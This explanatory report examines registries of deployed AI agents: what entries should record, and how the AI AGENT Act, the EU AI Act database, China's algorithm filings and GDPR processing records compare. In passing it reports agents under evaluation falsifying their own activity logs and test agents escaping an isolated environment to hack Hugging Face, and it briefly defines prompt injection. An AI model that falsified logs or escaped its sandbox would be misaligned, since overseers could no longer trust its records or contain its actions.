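# Registries of deployed AI agents: what they should record and who should check them

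## What is a registry of AI agents, and what is it for?

A registry of AI agents is a list of the agents that organisations have deployed, which someone outside those organisations can consult or demand to see. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, accounts or other software. It can look up an order, send an email or make a payment, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions.

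Governments have long kept registries of other risky things. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) points to the US Food and Drug Administration's lists of food plants, drugs and medical devices, and to the EU's REACH rules, under which firms register chemicals they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. Government registries of agents are still mostly proposals. Senator Mark Warner wants a US federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). On 12 November 2026, Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on registering agents, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026).

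A hypothetical retailer runs a customer-service agent in three countries, using a model it buys from an AI company, the provider. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for its use. The agent reads order records, pays refunds of up to €200, and can call a second agent that deals with couriers. Each customer conversation starts a new running copy of the agent, called an instance, and the retailer starts 40,000 instances a day. These instances all belong to the same deployment, which is one configuration of an agent that one deployer uses for one purpose, with a fixed set of permissions. Permissions are the data an agent can read and the actions it can take, with their limits. The registry's record of a deployment is called an entry.

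### The parts of an agent

An agent works in a loop. It plans a step, acts, looks at the result and adjusts, until it finishes the task or stops to ask a person. The retailer's agent needs six parts to do this:

- The **model** reads the conversation and decides on the next step.
- The **instructions** are standing text about the agent's role and limits, for example that it may refund only goods that arrived late or damaged.
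- The **tools** are functions the model can call, here a search of the order database and a refund function.
- The **credentials** are the keys and accounts with which the agent gets into other systems. The account behind a tool may allow more than the tool was built for.
- The **memory** holds what the agent keeps from earlier steps or earlier conversations.
- **Other agents** can do part of the work. The courier agent has its own model, tools and credentials, and another firm may run it.

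There is no settled way to divide an agent into parts. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, includes the protocols agents use to communicate with tools and each other, the controls on the agent, and its logs. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, and uses "harness" to mean the instructions and guardrails. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the word for the whole layer of software and settings through which a model receives context, uses tools and keeps track of its work. Two deployers with identical agents could therefore correctly fill in a "harness" field on a registration form in different ways.

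### Why permissions and setting matter as much as the model

If the retailer used the same model to summarise internal meetings, few people outside the company would have reason to care. Once the model can access order records and issue refunds, it can leak customers' addresses or give money away. If every instance paid one refund at the limit, the total would be €8 million a day.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people supervise it. IMDA also lists factors that make an error more harmful, including access to sensitive data, the power to change records as well as read them, and actions that are hard to undo. It lists other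 factors that make an error more likely: a complex task, exposure to untrusted outside content, and a system from an outside vendor that the deployer cannot fully inspect. Most of these factors apply to the retailer's agent. Order records are personal data, and a refund may be hard to recover. Any customer can also type text meant to trick the model into misusing its tools, an attack known as prompt injection.

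An agent can have more autonomy for some tasks than for others, so a single word such as "supervised" can describe it badly. Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles password resets and similar requests without an engineer (60% of tickets). It diagnoses harder faults but needs an engineer's approval before it acts (30%), and it does not touch security changes or production releases (10%).

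The list of an agent's tools can also be misleading. Some agents operate a computer and browser the way a person does, so their one listed tool covers nearly everything. The accounts such an agent is logged into then mainly determine what it can do.

The model still matters. Anthropic notes that a single new generation of models can change what agents can do. But it also notes that the same agent has access to different data, and carries different stakes, on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Visibility into AI Agents* that testing a model before release cannot cover this, because deployers later retrain it, connect it to new tools and build software around it. This is the main reason to register deployments as well as models. A registry of models alone would have one entry for the retailer's bought-in model, no matter how many other companies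 had built agents on it or what they had allowed those agents to do.

### Four things called a registry

People use the word "registry", or "register", for at least four different lists.

A company's **internal inventory** is the list of agents it keeps for its own use. IMDA recommends issuing and tracking all agent identities, with their permissions, from one central system, so that the company can spot anomalies and remove identities it no longer needs. Many companies seem far from this. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents in use, while only about 20% had a set process for shutting down agents they no longer needed. A vendor of control tools ran the survey, so the figures are rough, but it is believable that companies lose track of agents, because an agent keeps following its instructions after the person who set it up changes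 jobs. Outside registries depend on the internal inventory because a deployer cannot register an agent it does not know about.

A **register held by an authority** contains entries that many deployers are legally required to submit. Officials can search it, and sometimes the public can too. The authority often has the power to check the entries. For example, under the US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous biological agents and toxins, laboratories disclose what they hold and who has access to it, and officials confirm the answers by inspection, as McKernon and colleagues describe.

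Anyone can read a **public register**. It can hold the same entries as the authority's list with some fields removed, or be a separate, shorter list. Its readers will mostly be customers, journalists and researchers, who cannot demand further documents when an entry is vague.

A **technical directory** is a list that software reads to find or authenticate other software. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five designs. One is the MCP Registry, which lists servers that give agents access to tools. Publishers log in with an account on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and must also prove control of a web domain to publish under its name. Another is the Agent Card, a file at a fixed web address in which an agent's operator describes its skills and how to log in to it. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is also a directory, but a company uses it to manage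 its own agents and their access rights, so it can also largely serve as an internal inventory.

A technically excellent directory can still leave out what an authority wants to know. Control of a domain proves who published an agent's description, but not whether the agent pays refunds or under what limits. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out a related legal gap in *Law at the Speed of AI*. Current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical authorisation to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. The researchers have a stake in this argument because they propose their own legal registry, but the gap is real. For example, the retailer's agent could appear in a directory under the name of a software contractor the customer has never heard of.

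### What a registry could be used for

A registry has five main uses, which differ in what information the person consulting it already has and what they need to find out.

| Use | What the searcher has | What the entry must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing an incident | A payment, message or call at a known time | The deployer's legal name, a contact, and the place where logs of single instances are kept |
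| Choosing whom to inspect | The whole list | Facts that officials can compare: purpose, permissions, volume, countries |
| Recalling a faulty model | A model's name and version | The exact version behind each deployment, and someone able to switch it off |
| Checking an agent's authority | A live agent with a request | Current permissions in machine-readable form, with proof that they belong to this agent |
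| Public scrutiny | A company's name, or a decision that affected someone | The purpose in plain language, and an address for complaints |

**Tracing.** After an incident, investigators need to know which system acted and under whose authority. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its update on technical safeguards, judged it too early to say whether the proposed methods would work at scale. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for identifiers fine enough to tell single instances apart. The retailer starts 14.6 million instances a year, so giving each one an entry makes little sense. An investigator can use the registry entry to find the retailer and the retailer's logs to find the instance, provided that the agent cannot edit those logs. In July 2026, according to *Who Can Say No?*, agents under evaluation falsified their own activity logs.

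Agents that start other agents make tracing harder. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) imagine a user whose agent creates several sub-agents to make scam calls. Each sub-agent gives the telephone company an identifier that links back to the original agent, and the police follow these links to the user. The authors concede that the police could probably also find the user through internet addresses, so identifiers would mostly save time. They also note that a scammer could run agents without identifiers, unless telephone companies refused to connect such agents.

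An authority with a small staff has to choose which deployments to inspect first, so it needs the same facts about every one. Some harms also can't be seen in any single deployment. In their paper on visibility, Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens, interviews and hires job candidates over a long period. A bias in its choices may show only when someone looks at how many companies use such agents. A few comparable facts about all deployers might help reveal such a bias, but detailed logs from just one would not help much.

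A registry could support recalls, because agents built on the same model can share its weaknesses, and a fault found in one may be present in thousands. The US regulator of medical devices keeps a database of unique identifiers, with model and version, to track devices throughout their life. An agent's entry would need to be similarly precise, since a model can change while its name stays the same. Chan and colleagues found that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system. The entry would also need to record the agent's own version. The technical proposal *AgentHub* (2025) would have each entry list the other agents and services the agent depends on, which is the information needed to find everyone a fault could affect.

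**Checking authority.** Suppose the retailer's agent asks a courier to send a parcel to a new address. The courier has to know within seconds whether the agent may do that. Estonia's planners want to be able to specify whether an agent may only view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or act within a financial limit, according to ERR News's *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). Listing such a limit is easy, but the courier also needs to be sure that nobody altered the information on the way, that it comes from its claimed author, and that it belongs to this agent rather than an impostor using a copied identifier. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital state, objected to the Estonian draft because registration does not make an agent secure without strong authentication and a way to sign, according to Daily Baltic's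 *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026).

**Public scrutiny.** A customer whose refund the agent refused wants to know that an agent made the decision, what it was supposed to do and where to complain. But *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that identifiers could let attackers target particular agents and their users. Even a harmless-looking field can be misused. If the entry published the €200 limit, fraudsters would know how much to ask for. Inspectors need that number, as does anyone comparing the risk of different retailers' agents, so a registry that serves several of these uses will have to show different readers different fields.

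### The closest precedents

Two duties in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, come closest to a registry of agents, and they have been in force since 2018, so they have a track record. Article 30 requires an organisation to keep a processing record, which lists its uses of personal data, the purpose of each use, the kinds of data and people involved, and the recipients. The organisation holds the record itself and must show it on request to the supervisory authority, the public body that enforces the law. The organisation must also complete an impact assessment, a written analysis of the harm a system could do and the measures against it, before it starts any use of personal data likely to put people at high risk. If the risk would stay high despite those measures, the organisation must consult the supervisory authority before it goes ahead.

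## What do existing laws and proposals ask for?

Lawmakers wrote both GDPR duties before AI agents were in common use, so neither mentions them. Two newer bills, one in Estonia and Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act in the United States, would register agents themselves. Most other newer schemes register something else, such as AI systems in high-risk uses, algorithms, or the companies that develop the most powerful models, so the hypothetical retailer's refund agent would be missing from most of these registers.

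### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) released a discussion draft of a bill on 29 June 2026, and the senator introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. The bill is mainly about competition. It would give people the right to let an agent of their choice shop, bank or manage social media accounts for them on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The platforms would have to maintain an interface for these agents.

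Only registered agents could use that interface. Senator Mark Warner's office says in its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* that this would protect against malicious apps that pose as helpful ones. Its example is "This Is Your Digital Life", the quiz app that collected Facebook users' data and led to the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

**Who registers.** The US Senate's discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would require any company that offers or operates such an agent to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before the agent first uses a platform's interface. People who run an agent only for their own use would also have to register, including someone who writes a shopping bot at home. The retailer would not have to register its refund agent, because the agent works for the retailer and no consumer has authorised it to act for them.

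The draft doesn't list what a provider must file. The FTC would set the terms of registration, and it might ask for a lot or for little more than a name and a promise to comply. Providers would not have to register each deployment separately. A company with one agent that books flights and another that moves money between bank accounts could have a single registration for both, although the FTC may set special terms for agents in particular kinds of business. The draft also doesn't require providers to report changes, such as a new model or a new permission.

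The FTC may let providers register by self-attestation (on their own word). The FTC or a certification body it recognises then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft requires registration before access, but not evaluation, so an agent could apparently act on people's accounts for almost six months before anyone outside its provider had looked at it.

A provider can also get a certificate from one of the recognised bodies, which must publish standards at least as strict as the law's and reassess providers periodically. The certificate creates a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so the FTC must assume that the provider is meeting its duties until evidence shows otherwise. This makes the certifiers' independence important, and the draft excludes any body that a single agent provider or platform owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one.

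**What the public sees.** The draft does not specify whether the public can read the register. It does require a platform that turns an agent away on privacy or security grounds to report its reasons to the FTC, and the public can read the report with personal and commercially sensitive details removed. A journalist might therefore find it easier to learn which agents a platform had refused than which had registered. NIST, the US standards agency, would also have to find or write technical standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration status, which would help platforms more than the public.

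Registered agents have duties that no contract can waive. They must follow the user's directions, avoid harming the user for their own benefit, protect the user's data, and keep it out of advertising. They may not pass their authority on to another company's agent without the user's specific consent. If an agent breaks these duties, the FTC can deregister its provider and seek penalties, with each affected user counting as a separate violation.

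The agent must also keep real-time records of what it does and show them to the user on request. These records would help a user who wants to know why an agent bought the wrong ticket. They would help investigators less, because the draft exempts records that the user has told the agent to delete, and a user who had set up an agent to commit fraud would have good reason to delete them.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, the introduced bill still includes registration before access, the presumption for certified agents, deregistration and penalties per user. The firm's summary does not mention self-attestation or the 180-day deadline, so those two details are certain only for the June draft. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee. Much of what the bill depends on does not exist yet, including ways to protect privacy and security when agents deal with platforms.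 Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* suggests this is probably why Warner began with a discussion draft.

As Davis Wright Tremaine points out, the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and deal with a platform as if they were the user. This gap could become large. Using the special interface triggers the duty to register, and these agents never use it. A provider could therefore avoid registration by building its agent this way, at least until platforms found a reliable way to detect and block it.

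When Warner introduced the bill, he cited a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation organisation METR found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack. The bill's security and record-keeping duties are relevant to such incidents, but its registry would not have listed these agents, because they were still in testing and no consumer had authorised them to do anything.

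### The EU database of high-risk AI systems

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets up a database that covers more kinds of AI than Warner's registry but registers them by use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, includes the changes the EU made in July 2026.

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk in two situations. One is when the system is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or is such a product itself, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. Annex I lists the relevant product laws. The other is when the system serves one of the sensitive uses in Annex III. These fall under biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The registration duty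 in Article 49 concerns the Annex III uses, and it falls on three groups:

- Providers of high-risk systems register themselves and the system before they put it on the market or into service.
- Providers that have concluded that their system is not high-risk, even though it serves an Annex III use, must register it too.
- Public bodies that deploy a high-risk system register their use of it and link it to the provider's entry.

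Private deployers register nothing, so if 200 companies use the same agent to screen job applicants, the database will contain one entry for the agent, and neither the applicants nor the authorities can use it to find out which companies they are. A registry of models has the same weakness. The refund agent would not appear in the database because customer service is not an Annex III use.

Article 71 makes the European Commission responsible for running the database and opens most of it to the public in a searchable, machine-readable form. Providers of AI for critical infrastructure register with national authorities instead. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Those entries are also shorter. For example, the entry for a high-risk police system omits the description of what data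 the system uses and how it works.

Providers enter their own data, and in every Annex III area except biometrics they also assess their own compliance. National market surveillance authorities can investigate afterwards. The 2026 changes give the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many agents whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. If a hiring agent runs on a model bought from an unrelated company, the national authority normally stays in charge. A provider that fails to register a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

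#### How a provider declares its own system not high-risk

Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that a system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. The system must do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people is always high-risk.

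Suppose a company sells an agent that reads job applications and puts each applicant's qualifications in a table for a recruiter. The company may reasonably call this preparatory work. It must write down its assessment before the sale and show it to a national authority on request, but it does not need approval. If the agent also scored the applicants, it would be profiling them, and the exemption would not apply. To judge the company's claim, an outsider therefore needs to know what the agent does with the applications and what the recruiter still does.

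In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish the duty to register such systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which Parliament and the Council adopted in July, kept the duty but shortened the entry. It deleted points 7 and 9 from Section B of Annex VIII, which lists what each entry must contain. The preamble calls registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but says the requirements should be simpler and more proportionate.

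| Information in the entry | High-risk system | System declared not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's name and contact details | Yes | Yes |
| Trade name and other identifying reference | Yes | Yes |
| Intended purpose | Yes, with components and functions | Yes |
| Data used and how the system works | Yes, briefly | No |
| Status, such as in service or recalled | Yes | Yes |
| EU countries where it is available | Yes | Removed in 2026 |
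| Certificate from an outside body | If there is one | No |
| Declaration of conformity, instructions for use | Yes | No |
| Which Article 6(3) condition applies | Not applicable | Yes |
| Summary of the reasons for the exemption | Not applicable | Removed in 2026 |

The entry for the job-application agent will now give its purpose and the condition "preparatory task", but not the reasons, for example that a recruiter reads every application in full. Without the list of countries, a Portuguese official who wants to check the exempted hiring tools on sale in Portugal will have to identify them some other way.

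The deleted summary was the part of the entry most likely to show that an exemption was doubtful. Under Article 80 of the Act, authorities must take the database into account when they check whether providers have wrongly exempted their systems. They can still demand the full assessment, but they first have to pick out a system. The public loses more, because it has no right to see the assessment. One argument for the shorter entry is that providers would have written the summary themselves and had every reason to make it sound convincing. But leaving it out seems to save them little work, since they must write the assessment anyway.

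Entries for police and border systems contained less information from the start. If a provider declares such a system not high-risk, even the closed section of the database does not record which of the four conditions the provider relied on.

#### What deployers and testers file

The entry for a public body that deploys a high-risk system is also short. It contains the body's contact details, the submitter's name, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of the body's fundamental rights and data protection assessments. The public can therefore find out that a benefits office uses a particular system. But no field in Annex VIII covers the actions an agent can take or the accounts it can use, so the public may not find out whether the office's agent only drafts decisions or also stops payments. The provider's instructions for use might describe what the agent can do, but they do not show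 which permissions this office has given it.

The Act has a separate form, in Annex IX, for high-risk systems that a provider is still testing in real-world conditions. Each test gets a unique EU-wide number, and the provider names the deployers taking part and reports if the test is suspended or ended. In this respect, authorities will know more about a hiring agent being tested with three employers than about the finished product used by 200. Only the Commission and the market surveillance authorities can read test entries, unless the provider agrees to publish them.

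#### When registration starts

The European Union's new regulation postpones the rules on high-risk AI, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

In practice, registration should begin in December 2027, although the wording of the postponement does not cover the duty to register. The postponement applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the relevant chapter, and the registration article is in Section 5. But the duty applies only to systems that a provider has classified under Article 6, which is in Section 1 and is therefore postponed.

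Many older systems may never have to register. The Act covers high-risk systems already on the market at the start date only if their design later changes significantly. Under the regulation's preamble, this rule applies to a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy before the start date can keep selling identical copies afterwards. A company that launches a hiring agent in November 2027 could keep it out of the database for years. Providers of agents often replace the underlying model, and they will have a strong incentive to argue that a new model is not a significant change of design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

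The regulation mentions agentic AI in a new list of codes. Outside assessment bodies use these codes to state which kinds of system they want permission to assess. The codes do not go into the database, so searching it will not separate agents from other software.

### China's algorithm filing system

Since March 2022, China's rules on recommendation algorithms in internet services have required providers to file their algorithms with the state if their services can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rules cover five kinds of algorithm, including those that rank, personalise or generate content and those that allocate work, such as assigning orders to delivery drivers. Generative AI services with the same kind of influence have also had to file since August 2023. These can include agents that are open to the public, but the rules do not single out agents.

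In China, a provider must file details of its algorithm within ten working days of launching its service. The filing includes the provider's name, the form of the service, the field in which it uses the algorithm, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a draft of the text that the authorities will publish. The national internet regulator or its provincial branch then has 30 working days to respond. If the documents are complete, it registers the algorithm, issues a number and publishes the filing; otherwise it refuses and gives reasons. The provider must display the number on its website or app, with a link to the published information.

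The rules set firmer deadlines than either Western scheme. A provider has 10 working days to report a change to the filed information and 20 to cancel a filing after ending the service. Warner's draft includes no duty to report changes, and the EU's annex requires providers to keep entries up to date but doesn't specify a number of days.

Under the text, officials accept a filing if its documents are complete, so they could accept an inaccurate one. They have separate powers to inspect algorithms and order security assessments. If they find that a provider obtained its filing with false documents, they can cancel it and, in serious cases, suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Even the highest fine is trivial for a large technology company, so the power to suspend updates is probably the greater deterrent.

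### Which schemes cover agents?

| Scheme | Status | What it lists | Would it list the retailer's refund agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | Bill in committee | Providers of agents that act for consumers on large platforms | No, the agent acts for the retailer |
| EU database | Law, in practice from December 2027 | AI systems for sensitive uses, and public bodies' use of them | No, refunds are not a listed use |
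| China's filing system | In force since 2022 | Algorithms in services that can influence public opinion | Doubtful, even if the retailer operated in China |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law | Large developers of frontier models | No, at most the company that developed its model |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary guidance | Agents, in the company's own inventory | Yes, but nobody outside could consult the list |

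The table omits Estonia's bill because too much depends on its detailed rules. The bill is broader than Warner's in at least one way, since its planners want it to cover each agent's permissions.

New York registers developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The state therefore knows which companies to question about those models, but its registry, like any registry of models, leaves out the businesses that build agents on them.

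Registering high-risk uses works better for a hiring agent than for an agent with broad permissions and no fixed purpose. A general office assistant that can read all of a company's email, edit its files and pay its invoices may have no Annex III use, so its provider has nothing to register. If a manager then asks it to rank job applicants, the use becomes sensitive even though the software hasn't changed. The provider may have ruled out that use in its instructions and may never learn of it. The database would not record the employer either, because private deployers do not register.

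Singapore's framework is specifically about agents, and the central inventory it recommends is closer to a list of deployments than anything in the EU database. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) have also published security guidance on agents. Both documents are advisory, so companies need not follow them or register anything with an authority. An official who wants to see a company's inventory needs a separate legal power. In the EU, Article 30 of the GDPR provides one for the part of the inventory that concerns personal data.

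## What did authorities do with the processing records that data protection law requires?

Before the GDPR, the EU's 1995 data protection law, Directive 95/46, generally required organisations to notify the supervisory authority, without being asked, before they began to process personal data by computer. The notification gave the organisation's name, the purpose, the kinds of people and data involved, the recipients, any planned transfers outside the EU, and a general description of security. The authority had to put all of this, except the security description, in a register that anyone could inspect.

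Countries could exempt low-risk processing, or companies that appointed a data protection officer. Germany relied heavily on the second exemption. The officer kept the list inside the company, and anyone could ask to see most of it.

In the United Kingdom, the Information Commissioner's office used the register mainly to collect fees and to prosecute organisations that failed to register, which was a crime. The annual fees funded the Commissioner's data protection work. Officials could easily prove that an organisation was missing from the register, but they learned little from the entries because organisations built them largely from standard descriptions for their line of work. Two letting agencies, for example, could have almost identical entries. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Britain kept the fee and a public list of those who had paid it, but dropped the descriptions of what they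 did with data.

The European Commission estimated in 2012 that notification cost businesses €130 million a year. Recital 89 of the GDPR, part of the law's preamble, explains why legislators abolished it. The recital, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 89 UK GDPR*, says that notification was a burden and did not always improve protection. It calls the duty "indiscriminate" and says that authorities should concentrate on processing likely to put people at high risk, such as processing that uses new technologies. It contains no evidence about how authorities had used the registers. Its objection to treating all processing alike would also apply to a law that made companies register every agent, including one that only books meeting rooms.

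### What Article 30 requires

The GDPR replaced the public register with the processing record, which the organisation keeps in writing and shows to the authority only on request. The public has no right to see it, although Spain requires its public bodies to publish theirs online. An organisation that breaks the GDPR's rules on these records can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover.

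The hypothetical retailer could describe the work of its refund agent like this:

| What Article 30 asks for | What the retailer might write |
|---|---|
| Name and contact details, including the data protection officer's | The retailer's legal name, address and officer |
| Purposes | Answering customers' questions and paying refunds |
| Kinds of people and data | Customers: contact details, orders, messages |
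| Kinds of recipients | Couriers, the supplier of the AI model |
| Transfers outside the EU | United States, under standard contract terms |
| Time limits for erasing data, where possible | Two years after the last order |
| Security measures in general terms, where possible | Encryption, restricted access, yearly tests |

These answers are reasonably good, but apart from naming the model's supplier, the retailer could have written the same entry when its own staff handled refunds. An inspector who read it would not learn that software now decides who gets money back, or that it can pay out €200 at a time. Article 30 is about data, so the records it requires have no field for what a system can do.

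If the model's supplier handles the customers' data on the retailer's behalf, it normally has to keep a record too. This record is shorter than the retailer's, but it must name every organisation on whose behalf the supplier handles personal data. An authority could therefore demand this record from one AI company and get a list of businesses that use its models on personal data. This may be the most useful part of Article 30 for finding agents, because the authority needs to know only the supplier.

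Otherwise an official has to choose an organisation and then ask for its record, because there is no central list that would show, for example, every retailer that has connected a particular model to its order database.

### The Irish sweep

In 2022 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) demanded processing records from thirty public and private organisations and gave each of them ten days to send them. The law had required the organisations to keep these records since May 2018, so in principle they only had to send an existing file.

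Some organisations missed the deadline for answering the authority's request. A late answer can have an innocent cause, such as a record spread over many departments' spreadsheets, but it also makes the authority wonder whether the organisation had a usable record before the request.

Other organisations sent records that the DPC could not fully read, because fields contained links to internal files that nobody outside the organisation could open. If the field for erasure deadlines contains only a link to the company's retention policy, for example, an inspector cannot see the deadlines. Employees are unlikely to notice the problem, because the links work for them.

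The DPC also found answers that filled a field without giving the required information. Some organisations had listed the kinds of data they processed as "personal data", which is true of everything in a processing record and so does not help an official tell a mailing list from a file of medical histories. Others had described their security as "appropriate security", which repeats the legal standard they were supposed to show they met. The wording of Article 30 partly encourages such answers, since it requires only "categories" of data and a "general description" of security.

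The DPC published guidance based on the results in 2023. It advised organisations to break the record down by department or function, include enough detail for an outsider to understand it, and keep it up to date. The guidance describes good and bad practice without scoring the thirty organisations, so it's hard to say how common each fault was. Thirty is also a small sample. The sweep is still valuable because the DPC asked for the records themselves, whereas all thirty organisations would probably have said yes if asked only whether they kept one.

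### Penalties for poor records

In several prominent cases, authorities penalised poor processing records together with more serious breaches. In 2021, Italy's authority fined two food delivery companies, Foodinho €2.6 million and Deliveroo €2.5 million, mainly over how they used algorithms to manage their riders. It also found that both companies' processing records were incomplete, one of many violations along with poor information for riders and missing impact assessments.

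In a similar case in 2022, Belgium's data protection authority fined IAB Europe, an association of online advertisers, €250,000 over a system that websites use to record whether visitors consent to advertising. The authority also found that IAB Europe had failed to keep a proper processing record for the system. A Brussels court annulled the decision on procedural grounds in 2025 but kept the fine.

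In all three cases the fine covered many breaches, so nobody can tell how much of it was for the gap in the record. The authorities were already investigating the system when they found the gap, so the duty to keep a record is a weak deterrent for a company that expects no investigation. The duty has some value once a case is open, because an authority can compare the record with what its inspectors see, and a system missing from the record suggests that the company had not thought about it properly.

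### The exemption for organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees

The GDPR has always exempted organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping a processing record, but the exceptions are so broad that few benefit. The exemption does not apply if the processing is likely to put people at risk, is more than occasional, or involves sensitive or criminal data. For example, a bakery that pays its staff every month processes personal data more than occasionally, so the exemption does not cover its payroll.

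In May 2025 the European Commission proposed a much wider exemption as part of Omnibus IV, a package of changes to EU business rules. It suggested a limit of 750 employees. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, later raised the limit to 1,000.

#### When it takes effect

Governments' representatives confirmed the agreed text only on 26 June 2026. Under that text, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026), the regulation enters into force on the twentieth day after its publication in the EU's Official Journal. In *A view from Brussels*, an opinion piece for an association of privacy professionals, Roccia had expected the package to enter into force over the summer of 2026, which proved too early.

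Parliament adopted the regulation on 24 November by 572 votes to 44, with 42 abstentions, according to *Imprese*, a report by the Italian news agency Radiocor. The Council had not yet formally adopted it when the European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) was last updated, on 27 November. The exemption therefore could not start before mid-December 2026, and the old limit of 250 employees applies until the exemption starts.

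#### What it changes

Under the new Article 30(5), an organisation with fewer than 1,000 employees has to record a use of personal data only in two situations:

- The use is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The test is the one that decides whether an organisation must carry out an impact assessment.
- The use is a core activity for which the organisation needs a data protection officer, because it involves regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, or large-scale use of sensitive or criminal data.

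Even then, the organisation has to record only that activity. A company with one high-risk hiring tool and forty ordinary uses of data would need a record with one entry.

The exemption's size limit counts only employees. The package defines a "small mid-cap" more narrowly, as a company with fewer than 1,000 employees and either a turnover of up to €200 million or a balance sheet of up to €172 million. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor had asked legislators to tie the exemption to the package's definitions of small and mid-sized companies, according to the EDPB's *Targeted modifications of the GDPR* (2025), but the final article does not. A company with 900 employees and a turnover of €5 billion can therefore use the exemption. This matters for agents because they let a company do a lot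 of business with few staff.

The authorities also asked legislators to make clear that public bodies could not use the exemption. The final text does so only in the preamble, and the article still refers to "an enterprise or an organisation".

If the retailer had 800 employees, it could probably leave its refund agent out of the record. Customer service is not its core business, order records are not usually sensitive data, and the retailer, assessing the risk to each customer separately, could plausibly argue that wrongly refusing a €200 refund is not a high risk to anyone's rights. It would not count the total of €8 million a day that the agent could pay out, because a loss to the retailer is not a risk to the people whose data it holds.

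#### The case for the exemption

The Commission's main argument is that companies face a sharp increase in obligations when they pass 250 employees, and that this "cliff-edge" can discourage them from expanding, according to its summary on Europalov, a Norwegian site about EU law. The original proposal would have extended relief to nearly 38,000 mid-sized companies.

Another argument for the change was that the existing exemption "did not always achieve its goal", in the words of Anu Talus, who chaired the Board and supported the change's general aim. Talus also called the record a useful tool for meeting other duties, such as telling people how an organisation uses their data, but thought smaller companies should be free to choose their own method. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, welcomed the change's limited scope, which left the GDPR's core principles and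 other obligations unchanged.

This support carries some weight because these officials have the right to demand the records, and they would have had good reason to object if they relied on the records every day. However, they were commenting on the first proposal, which set the limit at 750.

The exemption also fits the reasoning of Recital 89. If recording every newsletter and holiday rota does little to protect people, then companies and authorities might as well spend their time on the few uses of data that could do serious harm.

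#### The case against it

EDRi (2025), a network of European digital rights groups, objected most strongly to the way companies would decide whether they are exempt. Each company judges its own risk without having to consult the authority or write down its reasons, and it saves work if it concludes that the risk is low. If an authority later asks for the record, the company may answer that it has none because it saw no high risk, which leaves the authority with nothing to check. The final text did not fix this. The AI Act at least requires a provider to document such a judgement and register the system.

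EDRi also called "high risk" too vague a test. This objection seems weaker, because national authorities already have to publish lists of the kinds of processing that need an impact assessment. A company can check those lists for its hiring tool or camera system. But a new kind of agent may not be on any list, and then the company has to judge the risk itself.

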